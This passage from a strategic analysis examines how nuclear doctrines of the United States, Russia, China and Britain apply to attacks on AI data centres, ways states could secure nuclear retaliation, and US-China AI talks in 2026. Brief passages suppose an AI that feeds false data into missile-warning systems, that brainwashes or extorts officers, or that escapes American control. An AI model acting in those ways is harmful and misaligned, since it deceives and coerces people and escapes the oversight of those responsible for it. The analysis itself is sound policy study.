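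The absence of public proposals to attack American AI projects is also weak evidence that nobody in Beijing or Moscow is considering an attack. The United States studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and those studies stayed secret for decades. China's public denials about Volt Typhoon differed from what its officials reportedly hinted in private. Chinese scholars who publish in open journals may know nothing of military plans, and officers who know of them cannot publish. Yuan notes that little public information exists even about how far China has brought AI into its nuclear forces.

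If a government would probably publish nothing about sabotage whether or not it had plans for it, its silence should hardly change anybody's mind about whether such plans exist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government with plans had a 5 per cent chance of revealing them in public writing, and a government without plans had a 1 per cent chance of publishing something that looked like them. An observer who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would, after seeing nothing, still put the chance of a plan at about 49 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99)).

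Silence is better evidence about deterrence, because a government cannot deter its rival with a threat the rival has never heard. Neither Beijing nor Moscow is publicly known to have told Washington which AI project would provoke an attack. They may have done so privately, or they may expect Washington to work it out. If neither is true, they could still sabotage an American project, but the Americans would learn what provokes an attack only after they had done it.

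## Nuclear doctrine and attacks on AI infrastructure

No nuclear power is publicly known to have promised to defend AI data centres with nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China and Britain publish statements, which strategists call declaratory policy, about when they would use nuclear weapons. Some of the wording is broad enough to cover an attack on a data centre. A government may ignore its published policy in a crisis, and some of these statements are vague on purpose, but an attacker would still read them to judge how dangerous an attack might be.

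### The United States

The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued by the first Trump administration, says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems.

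The passage lists targets, not weapons, so a cyberattack could qualify as well as a missile strike. Robert Soofer and Greg Weaver, two of the review's main authors, told reporters that it only gave more examples and did not change the circumstances in which a president might order a nuclear strike, according to Defense News' *Yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018). General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "all we did is add one sentence" to the 2010 policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, counts two new sentences and argues that they greatly widen the range of circumstances considered extreme.

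A data centre is civilian infrastructure, but an attack on one would also have to be "significant" and "strategic", and the review sets no minimum level of damage for either. Losing a single site would leave most American developers unharmed and seems a weak reason for nuclear war, though a president who believed that AGI would decide the balance of power might disagree. That belief would probably also be the attacker's motive, so the most likely attacks are also the ones that Washington would be most inclined to call strategic.

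The Biden administration removed the list of targets. According to the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but they also deter a "narrow range" of other attacks with "strategic effect". Under this wording, whether an attack qualifies depends on how much harm it does. Ruining a training run would almost certainly not qualify, while a cyberattack that disabled the country's missile warning system probably would.

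The Biden administration had considered two stricter policies: promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. It rejected both for the time being because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", but it kept the sole-purpose declaration as a long-term goal. The review does not say whether those weapons include AI.

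The second Trump administration has not written a new nuclear posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that none was planned and that the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed in August that declaratory policy would stay the same.

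It is unclear which policy they meant. The 2022 review is the most recent, but Colby praised the 2018 one. Liang points out that both allow the United States to use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. But the difference matters for a data centre, because only the 2018 review names civilian infrastructure.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 partly tested this doctrine. The 2018 wording extends to the infrastructure of American partners, which would include Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Iran had none, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a similar attack by China on American soil.

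### Russia

Russia's doctrine is more specific about attacks on nuclear forces. The 2020 version, translated by the American research organisation CNA as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), lists four conditions that would make nuclear use possible. One is an attack on "critically important" state or military sites whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation. Another is a conventional attack that threatens the "very existence of the state".

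President Putin approved a new version, the *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, on 19 November 2024. It keeps the condition about disrupting retaliation, now applied to "elements of critically important state or military infrastructure". The small differences in wording between the two English versions may not reflect changes in the Russian, because one is an informal translation and the other is official.

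Two other changes are clearly substantive. A conventional attack now has to create only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus, a lower standard than endangering the state's existence. The 2024 version also adds a fifth condition, reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have launched on a massive scale and crossed the Russian border.

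An AI-enabled attack on Russia's nuclear command network would closely fit the condition about infrastructure. The condition does not require explosives, deaths or an existing war, so an attack with malicious software could meet it. An attack on a civilian data centre would meet it only if nuclear forces depended on the site.

In a missile strike on a civilian data centre, the type of missile could matter more than the target. Russia's first condition for nuclear use is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory. It does not specify nuclear warheads, because radar cannot show what a warhead contains. A single conventional ballistic missile aimed at a server hall would therefore meet the condition, while a few cruise missiles probably would not count as the "massive" launch required for those weapons.

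These conditions permit a nuclear response but do not require one. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian radar station that watches for incoming nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 Ukraine destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers on their airfields. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. Its submarines and land-based missiles could still have retaliated, so Moscow could reasonably judge that neither attack had disrupted its ability to do so. That judgement would be harder to make after an AI-enabled attack on the whole command system.

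### China

China's published policy is the simplest. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council white paper that also called for human control of weapons, repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years.

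China most recently restated the policy at the United Nations on 16 October 2026. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that the policy had not changed and would not, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reported that Li also urged other nuclear powers to abandon policies based on first use.

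Taken literally, the pledge means that China would not use nuclear weapons in response to any attack on its data centres, whether by hackers or missiles. China also could not use them even while an enemy was destroying its nuclear forces with conventional bombs or disabling them with software.

Many foreign analysts doubt that China would keep its no-first-use pledge if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces. Cunningham and Fravel predicted in 2015 that China would allow "limited ambiguity" about the pledge to discourage conventional attacks on its nuclear arsenal without building a much bigger one. In its 2023 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon judged that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened the survival of China's nuclear forces or their command system. Some Chinese officers have proposed spelling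 out such an exception. China's leaders have never publicly adopted one, and the pledge as worded applies "under any circumstances".

China could also break the pledge by mistake. The white paper describes improvements to early warning and "rapid response". If an AI-enabled attack fed false data into the warning system, Chinese leaders might fire in the belief that they were retaliating against American nuclear missiles already on their way.

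On declared policy alone, the United States would run less nuclear risk by attacking a Chinese AI project than China would by attacking an American one. An American planner could not rely heavily on this difference, because nobody can verify a promise about future decisions and China could retaliate in many non-nuclear ways. But the difference adds to the earlier reasons for thinking the leading state is the more likely attacker.

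### Britain

Britain is the only one of the four whose nuclear policy explicitly refers to emerging technologies. Its Integrated Review of March 2021 repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, but reserved the right to review this promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made that necessary.

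The reservation applies only to non-nuclear states, because the promise never covered nuclear powers. Britain therefore did not need an exception for an AI-enabled attack by Russia or China. Against them, it relies on a general statement that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies, and it is deliberately ambiguous about when and how it would use them. The reservation's wording shows that British officials could imagine a new technology as destructive as a chemical or biological weapon, but the review does not name AI as one.

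### Four hypothetical attacks

The table shows how each country's published wording applies to attacks on sites in its own territory. "Not mentioned" means the wording neither names the act nor clearly includes it, which leaves the government free to decide.

| Attack | United States | Russia | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation of a training run | Not mentioned, and too small to fit either review | Not mentioned | No nuclear response, under the pledge | Not mentioned |
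| Cyberattack that shuts down a civilian data centre | Possible only if the harm is "strategic" | Not mentioned, unless nuclear forces depend on the site | No nuclear response, under the pledge | Not mentioned |
| Missile strike on that data centre | Possible only if the harm is "strategic" | Possible if the missiles are ballistic, the air attack is massive or sovereignty is at risk | No nuclear response, under the pledge | Not mentioned, and left to "extreme circumstances" |
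| Attack on a site shared with nuclear command | Named in 2018, and covered in 2022 if the effect is strategic | Named, if it would disrupt nuclear retaliation | No nuclear response, under the pledge, but analysts dispute this | Not mentioned, and left to "extreme circumstances" |

Under declared doctrine, covert sabotage would therefore carry the least nuclear risk for an attacker, and it also best fits how nuclear powers have behaved toward one another. The danger is much greater for attacks in the last row, which an attacker might carry out without meaning to. Cloud companies sell computing to armed forces as well as to banks and AI laboratories, and an outsider may not know what runs in a given building or which cables and substations it shares with a military base. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* warns that American forces might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold"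 for an enemy's nuclear use.

### Extending the nuclear threat to AI infrastructure

A government worried about attacks on its AI projects could declare that its nuclear weapons protect them. Otherwise, the argument goes, a rival might think it could bomb a data centre without risking nuclear war. In the earlier worked example, a strike stopped being worthwhile once the attacker's estimate of the chance of nuclear war rose from 5 to 9 per cent. A declaration could therefore deter an attack by making a small chance of nuclear retaliation look somewhat larger, even if retaliation still seemed unlikely.

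Officials have defended more specific nuclear threats in this way before. The Pentagon presented the 2018 wording on non-nuclear attacks as a clarification of long-standing policy, and Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, said it was "stabilizing" and would lower the risk of nuclear use, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, similarly argues that Russia's 2024 doctrine should make an adversary less likely to act on a mistaken belief that Moscow is about to use nuclear weapons.

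The main objection is that nobody would believe the threat. An attack on a remote data centre might kill a few dozen people, while a nuclear response could kill millions on both sides. The 2022 review accepts that the threat of a nuclear response "may not be credible" in some circumstances involving China and Russia. Colby has said that the costs of all-out nuclear strikes could be "way out of proportion to whatever we’re fighting about", and that political leaders would more plausibly refuse to order them.

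Colby proposes adding smaller, more limited nuclear options, which would make the declaration a little more believable. But using even one small nuclear weapon in retaliation for an attack on a data centre would be the first nuclear attack since 1945, against a country able to reply in kind. The 2022 review warns that nuclear use by an adversary, whatever the size of the weapon, could lead to "uncontrolled escalation", and American first use would carry the same danger.

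A declaration could also push a government into a response it would not otherwise choose. If a rival attacked anyway, the president would have to carry out the threat or show that American nuclear threats were sometimes empty, which would worry allies who depend on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a declaration there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a strike on American data centres, and a 5 per cent chance that such a strike leads to nuclear war. The annual risk of nuclear war from this source is then 0.1 per cent (0.02 × 0.05). If a declaration halved the chance of a strike but raised the chance of escalation to 20 per cent, because the president felt bound to act, the annual risk would double to 0.2 per cent (0.01 × 0.20). A declaration makes nuclear war less likely only if it reduces the chance of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance that an attack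 escalates.

Rivals could also test the threshold for nuclear retaliation. They might start by interrupting a site's cooling for an afternoon, which no president would answer with nuclear weapons, and then try something slightly worse. The government would have to decide which of thousands of commercial data centres it had promised to protect and how much damage would warrant retaliation. It would also need to be sure who was responsible, and criminals or a third country might have reason to make an attack look Chinese.

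Finally, the declaration might alarm the rival it was meant to deter. A nuclear guarantee would be a quick and easy form of the fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against. If rivals believed it, MAIM's threat of sabotage would be much weaker. Even if they did not, they might take it as evidence that Washington thought the project was worth a nuclear war.

The case against a general declaration seems stronger. Vague wording already gives an attacker some reason to fear nuclear retaliation, without obliging the victim to carry it out. The argument for clarity is stronger for sites that serve nuclear command, because an attack there could threaten the victim's ability to retaliate, and the threat of a nuclear response is more credible. But the American and Russian texts already cover those sites, and naming particular buildings would help an enemy choose targets.

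### Building a disarming capability

None of the four countries has publicly said it would use nuclear weapons because a rival had built the means to disarm it. The American reviews refer to attacks, and China's pledge rules out using nuclear weapons first. Britain's reservation, like a similar one in the 2018 American review, would let it change its promise to countries without nuclear weapons in response to a new technology, but the technology would not by itself be grounds for a strike.

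Among nuclear doctrines, Russia's 2024 doctrine comes closest to covering a rival's AGI project. It lists several "military risks" that nuclear deterrence is meant to neutralise, including a rival's possession and deployment of missile defences, precision conventional weapons and armed drones, and its development of anti-satellite weapons. An AI that made these systems much more effective would add to those risks. However, the doctrine lists the conditions for using nuclear weapons separately, and all of them involve an attack or a launch.

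The distinction between building a weapon and using it is less clear for cyberattacks. A missile interceptor can stay in its silo until it is launched, but a program meant to disable a rival's nuclear command network may have to be inside that network long before it is used. If Russia found such a program, it could argue that the rival had already taken action affecting Russian critical infrastructure, even though nothing had stopped working. Whether this would meet the Russian condition depends on what "affecting" means, which the doctrine does not define.

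The United States seeks a partial disarming capability under its policy of damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that this policy requires U.S. forces to be able to destroy enemy nuclear weapons on the ground, intercept them in flight, or disable them by other means.

The damage limitation requirement may soon weaken. NBC News reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon's strategy review would give damage limitation less emphasis, although Colby and Correll did not confirm this directly. Colby did say that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody’s going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". According to Liang, this came close to admitting that each country is vulnerable to the other, which Washington has traditionally refused to do. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good,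 the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that dropping the requirement would make Russia and China less likely to launch early in a crisis for fear of losing their weapons. China would probably want more than a change of emphasis, since a later president could restore the policy and the sensors would remain.

These doctrines cover only the use of nuclear weapons. They do not set out when a government would hack or bomb an AI project, so a state building a disarming capability could still be attacked, even though building one does not meet the doctrines' conditions for nuclear use. A state that feared losing its deterrent would have to act before its published conditions had been met. If it attacked a site connected to the rival's nuclear command, the attack might meet the rival's conditions.

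## Secure retaliation and restraint as alternatives to attack

A government that fears a rival's AI project will undermine its nuclear deterrent can strengthen the deterrent instead of attacking the project. Moscow has been strengthening its deterrent for more than forty years, and Beijing appears to be doing so now. The country that leads in AI can also make an attack less tempting by protecting its projects, threatening retaliation or giving its rival less to fear.

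### How Moscow responded to missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to stop ballistic missiles with weapons on the ground and in space. A working shield would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate, and within days its leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm his country.

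Soviet industry wanted space weapons of its own, but a mock-up of a laser station failed to reach orbit in May 1987. Scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued for overwhelming a shield instead of building one, because they expected a decoy or an extra warhead to cost much less than the interceptor needed to stop it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years, but Reagan refused. No public evidence shows that the Soviet Union attacked or sabotaged SDI.

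Soviet leaders also feared a sudden strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which would allow retaliation even if the leadership was dead. According to *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff failed, the decision would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

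Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command, later argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely because a leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American president who did not know about it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

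The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Fearon thinks this decision and Russian worries about American missile defence helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a fast, long-range, self-steering torpedo that is nuclear-powered and carries a nuclear warhead. Russia also developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences, and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. In 2019, an explosion during work on a nuclear-powered weapon killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to Burevestnik. Avangard entered service that December, 17 years after the treaty ended. Russia did not announce long-range tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon until October 2025.

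Russia built these weapons to counter American missile defenses that could not have stopped the weapons it already had. The United States had 44 interceptors designed to hit intercontinental missiles, while Russia had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. Russian leaders worried about what the defenses might become, much as a government might worry about a rival's unfinished AI project.

### China's growing arsenal

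The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had 290 nuclear warheads in early 2019 and at least 600 in January 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave a similar figure for 2024 and predicted more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 in their military stockpiles. China built about 300 missile silos in three desert fields, mostly between 2020 and 2022, and the Pentagon believes China has put missiles in more than 100 of them.

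China has not explained the increase. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in 2023 that China was responding largely to American missile defences and precision weapons, which made its small arsenal look less likely to survive. Other analysts think China wants the status of a larger arsenal, or more freedom to fight a conventional war over Taiwan. The build-up began before large language models attracted much military attention, so AI cannot have been its original cause.

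In all these cases, a government that feared for its deterrent responded by building weapons or negotiating rather than attacking the rival's programme. But American missile defences improved slowly, and both countries could still retaliate while they worked on a response, so waiting did them little harm. A government that expected an AI to threaten its submarines within a year would have less time, and there is no close Cold War precedent for that.

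### What a threatened state could build

The times and costs below are rough, and depend heavily on what a country already has.

| Measure | Threat it answers | Cost | Time | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More submarines and mobile launchers | Better search by satellite and sonar | Tens of billions of dollars or more | 5 to 10 years | An arms race |
| Decoys | Software that picks out real launchers | Low to moderate | 1 to 3 years | Misplaced confidence, or a rival that overestimates the arsenal |
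| Isolated command links | Hacking | Moderate | 1 to 5 years | Slower orders, including orders to stop |
| Launch on warning | Destruction of missiles before they can fire | Low if warning sensors exist | Months, or years without sensors | Nuclear war after a false alarm |
| Delegated or automatic launch | Death of the leadership | Low | Months to a few years | Unauthorised or accidental launch |
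| Weapons placed near the enemy in advance | Near-perfect missile defence | Uncertain | Years | Theft, loss of control, or war if the enemy finds them |

Submarines are the slowest retaliatory forces to build. The US Navy began full construction of the first of its 12 Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expects it to be delivered in 2028 or 2029. The whole class will cost more than $120 billion. Silos are much quicker to build, as China has shown. Even empty silos can help, because an attacker must target every silo that might hold a missile.

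Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries that fear a transparent ocean could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines could not follow them there. But a lake is much smaller than an ocean, and Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

Decoys can work well until the attacker learns to recognise them. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and 80 decoys that look identical from above, and an attacker can hit 30 targets. The attacker would destroy 6 launchers on average and leave 14. If its AI learned to rule out nine decoys in ten, only 28 possible targets would remain, and it could hit them all. The defender might not discover the change until the attack. A country that relies on decoys therefore has to keep testing them against the best recognition software it can build, which is harder if it is behind in AI.

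Isolating command links means cutting nuclear networks off from all others, so that an outside hacker has no way in. Fearon expects that nuclear powers have already done much of this and could do it more rigorously. Some orders must still travel by radio, and he suggests protecting them with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that the victim would eventually repair a disabled command system, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

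Isolation does not stop an enemy from bribing, threatening or deceiving an officer on the inside. Fearon is not sure what could be done about an AI that could brainwash or extort anyone, but he adds that a country facing one might have several more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, so the attacker gains nothing by aiming at the missiles, but a false alarm could start a war. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system falsely detected five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he did not think the United States would start a war with only five. An AI that could feed convincing false data into a warning system might simulate an attack with five hundred missiles, which an officer would have less reason to dismiss.

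A state that fears an attack will kill everyone who can order retaliation can delegate that authority to more officers or to a machine. Perimeter kept people in the decision, but those people, cut off from their superiors, had to judge whether a nuclear war had really begun. A fully automatic system would remove that human judgement and give an AI-equipped enemy a new target. The enemy might prevent retaliation by corrupting the system's inputs, or might trigger it by mistake in the attempt.

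The most alarming option Fearon discusses is hiding nuclear weapons in advance in the enemy's country, in the oceans or in remote orbits. He raises it to show that even a perfect missile shield would not end nuclear vulnerability, since a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. He mentions that Poseidon could perhaps wait on the seabed, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields.

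This option has serious drawbacks as a policy. A 1967 treaty prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty prohibits them on the seabed beyond coastal waters. A hidden bomb is far from the guards and locks that normally protect it, so its owner might lose control of it. The rival country could also reasonably see it as a weapon for a surprise attack, because it could explode without warning. The Soviet missiles that the United States discovered in Cuba in 1962 nearly started a war, even though they were on an ally's territory rather than inside the United States. A government that hid a weapon to protect its own ability to retaliate could therefore make its rival fear being disarmed too.

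### A gap between threat and protection

Suppose that a government expects its rival to be able to disarm it in five years, and that new submarines will take eight. If it starts building at once, it will be exposed for three years. More generally,

exposure = D + P − R

where P is the time that protection takes, R is the time until the rival can disarm the country, and D is how long the government waits before it starts. If the result is zero or less, there is no gap. Waiting two years for better intelligence would lengthen the exposure in this example from three years to five.

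The government would not know R. If it thought R was equally likely to be three, five or ten years, the corresponding gaps would be five years, three years and none. It would have to decide how much to spend on preparing for a five-year gap, even though there might be no gap.

Faster measures could cover some of the three years. A navy can send more of its existing submarines to sea within weeks, though this tires crews and delays maintenance. Decoys and better-isolated command links could be ready before year five if work began soon. None of these measures would make the force as safe as the new submarines would, but they might leave an attacker unsure of success.

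An attack on the rival's AI project could also narrow the gap, by increasing R. But in the earlier examples, an attack that destroyed 40 per cent of a project's computing delayed it by eight months, which was one of the larger delays. That would reduce the exposure from 36 months to 28. Bringing the submarines forward by a year would reduce it to 24 without any risk of retaliation. Sabotage would be more attractive to a government that could not speed up its own programme.

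Launch on warning could cover the whole gap, but it would add a risk of accidental nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disarming attack during the gap is 2 per cent a year, and that launch on warning lowers it to 0.5 per cent but adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of accidental nuclear war. Over three years, the combined risk falls from about 5.9 per cent to about 4.4 per cent, so the policy looks worthwhile if both disasters are equally bad. If the government kept the policy for 20 years, however, the risk of accidental war alone would reach about 18 per cent. A government could plausibly keep it that long, since Russia still had Perimeter on duty two decades after the Cold War ended.

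### Mueller's three approaches

The leading state can also affect whether a rival attacks. Mueller groups the leading state's options into three approaches: protecting its AI projects, threatening to respond to an attack, and reassuring and rewarding a rival that does not attack.

Protection covers the defensive measures described earlier. Mueller also counts striking the rival's means of attack first as protection, although he warns that this could start a major war. Defensive measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't remove any of the reasons for wanting one. A Chinese government that feared for its submarines would fear an American project just as much if the project had better air defences.

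Threats have the same limitation. They may be especially weak against a state that thinks it is losing the race, because it might accept damage to its own AI industry in return for damage to the leader's. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen. He notes that a state can make a threat more believable by publicly committing to it, or by placing likely targets near civilians so that a strike would look more like an escalation. The second method contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build in remote places.

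Reassurance is the only one of the three that addresses the motive for attack. The possibilities Mueller lists include joint AI development by American and Chinese companies, openness about what a project is for, and leaving American AI infrastructure deliberately vulnerable. Even an international project without China might help if Beijing expected America's allies to moderate American behaviour. But he thinks reassurance is more promising with other countries than with China, at least in the near term. Foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and give more weight to actions than to words. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange, since private companies own the data centres and many of them duplicate one another.

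The approaches can undermine one another. A state cannot make its data centres both as safe and as exposed as possible, and technology it shares to calm a rival may also help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that serve one purpose without harming the others. His main examples are spare capacity and the ability to trace attacks, because neither gives a state much new power to attack. But American companies may resist paying for spare capacity if they do not share the government's worry.

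None of Mueller's examples of reassurance deals directly with nuclear forces, which are the main concern of a government that fears being disarmed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, by limiting missile defences for three decades. Today, countries might promise to limit missile defences again, or not to use AI to track each other's missile submarines. Inspectors could count interceptors, but they would find it much harder to confirm that nobody was running submarine-tracking software on sonar data.

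### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals produced them. They present the strategy as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI, not as a plan to win the race or slow it.

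The strategy mainly reduces the leading country's reasons to attack. A government that expects to be able to counter whatever weapons a rival develops has less need to stop the rival from developing AGI. That matters if Burdette and Demelash are right that a state guarding a monopoly is the likelier attacker. The strategy offers less to China, which might worry that an America able to counter new weapons could also counter Chinese nuclear missiles. If China adopted the same strategy, both countries might feel safer, provided neither's countermeasures threatened the other's ability to retaliate.

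Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. They would watch each other's programmes closely, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and strengthen society as a whole against AI-enabled attacks. Staying level would address dominance fear more directly than anything in AGI Rideout. But each country would judge for itself what "level" meant, and could mistake the other's effort to keep up for an attempt to get ahead.

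### Making a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. In their simple model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack first. A may be restrained or aggressive, and B cannot tell which. A can make a promise and loses m if it breaks that promise. If an aggressive A would gain V by subduing B, the promise prevents war only if m is at least V.

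For example, if V is 100 and A would lose only 20 in reputation by breaking the promise, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait and then break it. B can foresee this, so the promise does not reassure B. If A would also lose assets worth 80, even an aggressive A would have no reason to break its word, and B could safely hold back.

Spending money up front does not help in the same way. If A spent 50 on a gesture of goodwill, an aggressive A would still come out 50 ahead after subduing B, and would also have avoided B's attack. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state has more to gain from such a gesture than a restrained one, so B learns nothing about A's intentions from it. A believable promise has to penalize later betrayal or make it impossible.

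Some of the proposed measures could begin soon. American officials could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording would matter, because a past bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week, whereas an AI-enabled strike might involve no troops and be over in hours. Congress could also demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, although new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that the weapons were about to appear.

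Other ideas are far more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest find a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They accept that no American government would agree to such constraints today.

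As with automatic nuclear launch, somebody could deceive the sensors that the automatic versions rely on. An enemy could fake evidence of an American first strike to make the United States disable its own systems. An aggressive American government might fake evidence of a foreign attack to unlock its weapons. The United States could also build new weapons without the constraints, so a rival would need to verify that no such weapons existed.

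Even a fully credible promise of this kind would address only a rival's fear that the United States would disarm or conquer it. The rival could still fear losing markets, influence or a claim to Taiwan, or fear that the AI would escape American control.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far tried a much milder form of reassurance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the September 2026 summit, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The published results were brief. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to exchange views on "risks and benefits", although the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

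In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other. They do not limit AI development, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement. They therefore require far less sacrifice than the commitments that Patell and Guest consider necessary in the hardest cases. They could still help with the false alarms and unexplained failures that might start a crisis by mistake.

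Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would mainly address the fear of losing control of AI, since better testing could show whether a developer understands its own system. It would do little to reassure a government worried about what a well-controlled system could do to its missiles.

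Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

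If both governments kept this promise, neither could adopt a fully automatic launch system, which is one of the most dangerous responses to fear of disarmament. The promise would probably still allow a system like Perimeter, with officers in a bunker, and a disarming strike planned by an AI and ordered by a president. It makes accidental war less likely, but it gives China no additional reason to believe its nuclear forces would survive a disarming strike.

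American actions that week also did not match the promise. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen. If Mueller is right that rivals trust actions more than words, the restrictions may increase dominance fear in Beijing more than the talks reduce it. The restrictions could also slow China's development of AI systems that might help to hide missiles and defend command networks.

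Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government mentions missile defence, submarine tracking or attacks on each other's AI projects in its published terms for the dialogue.
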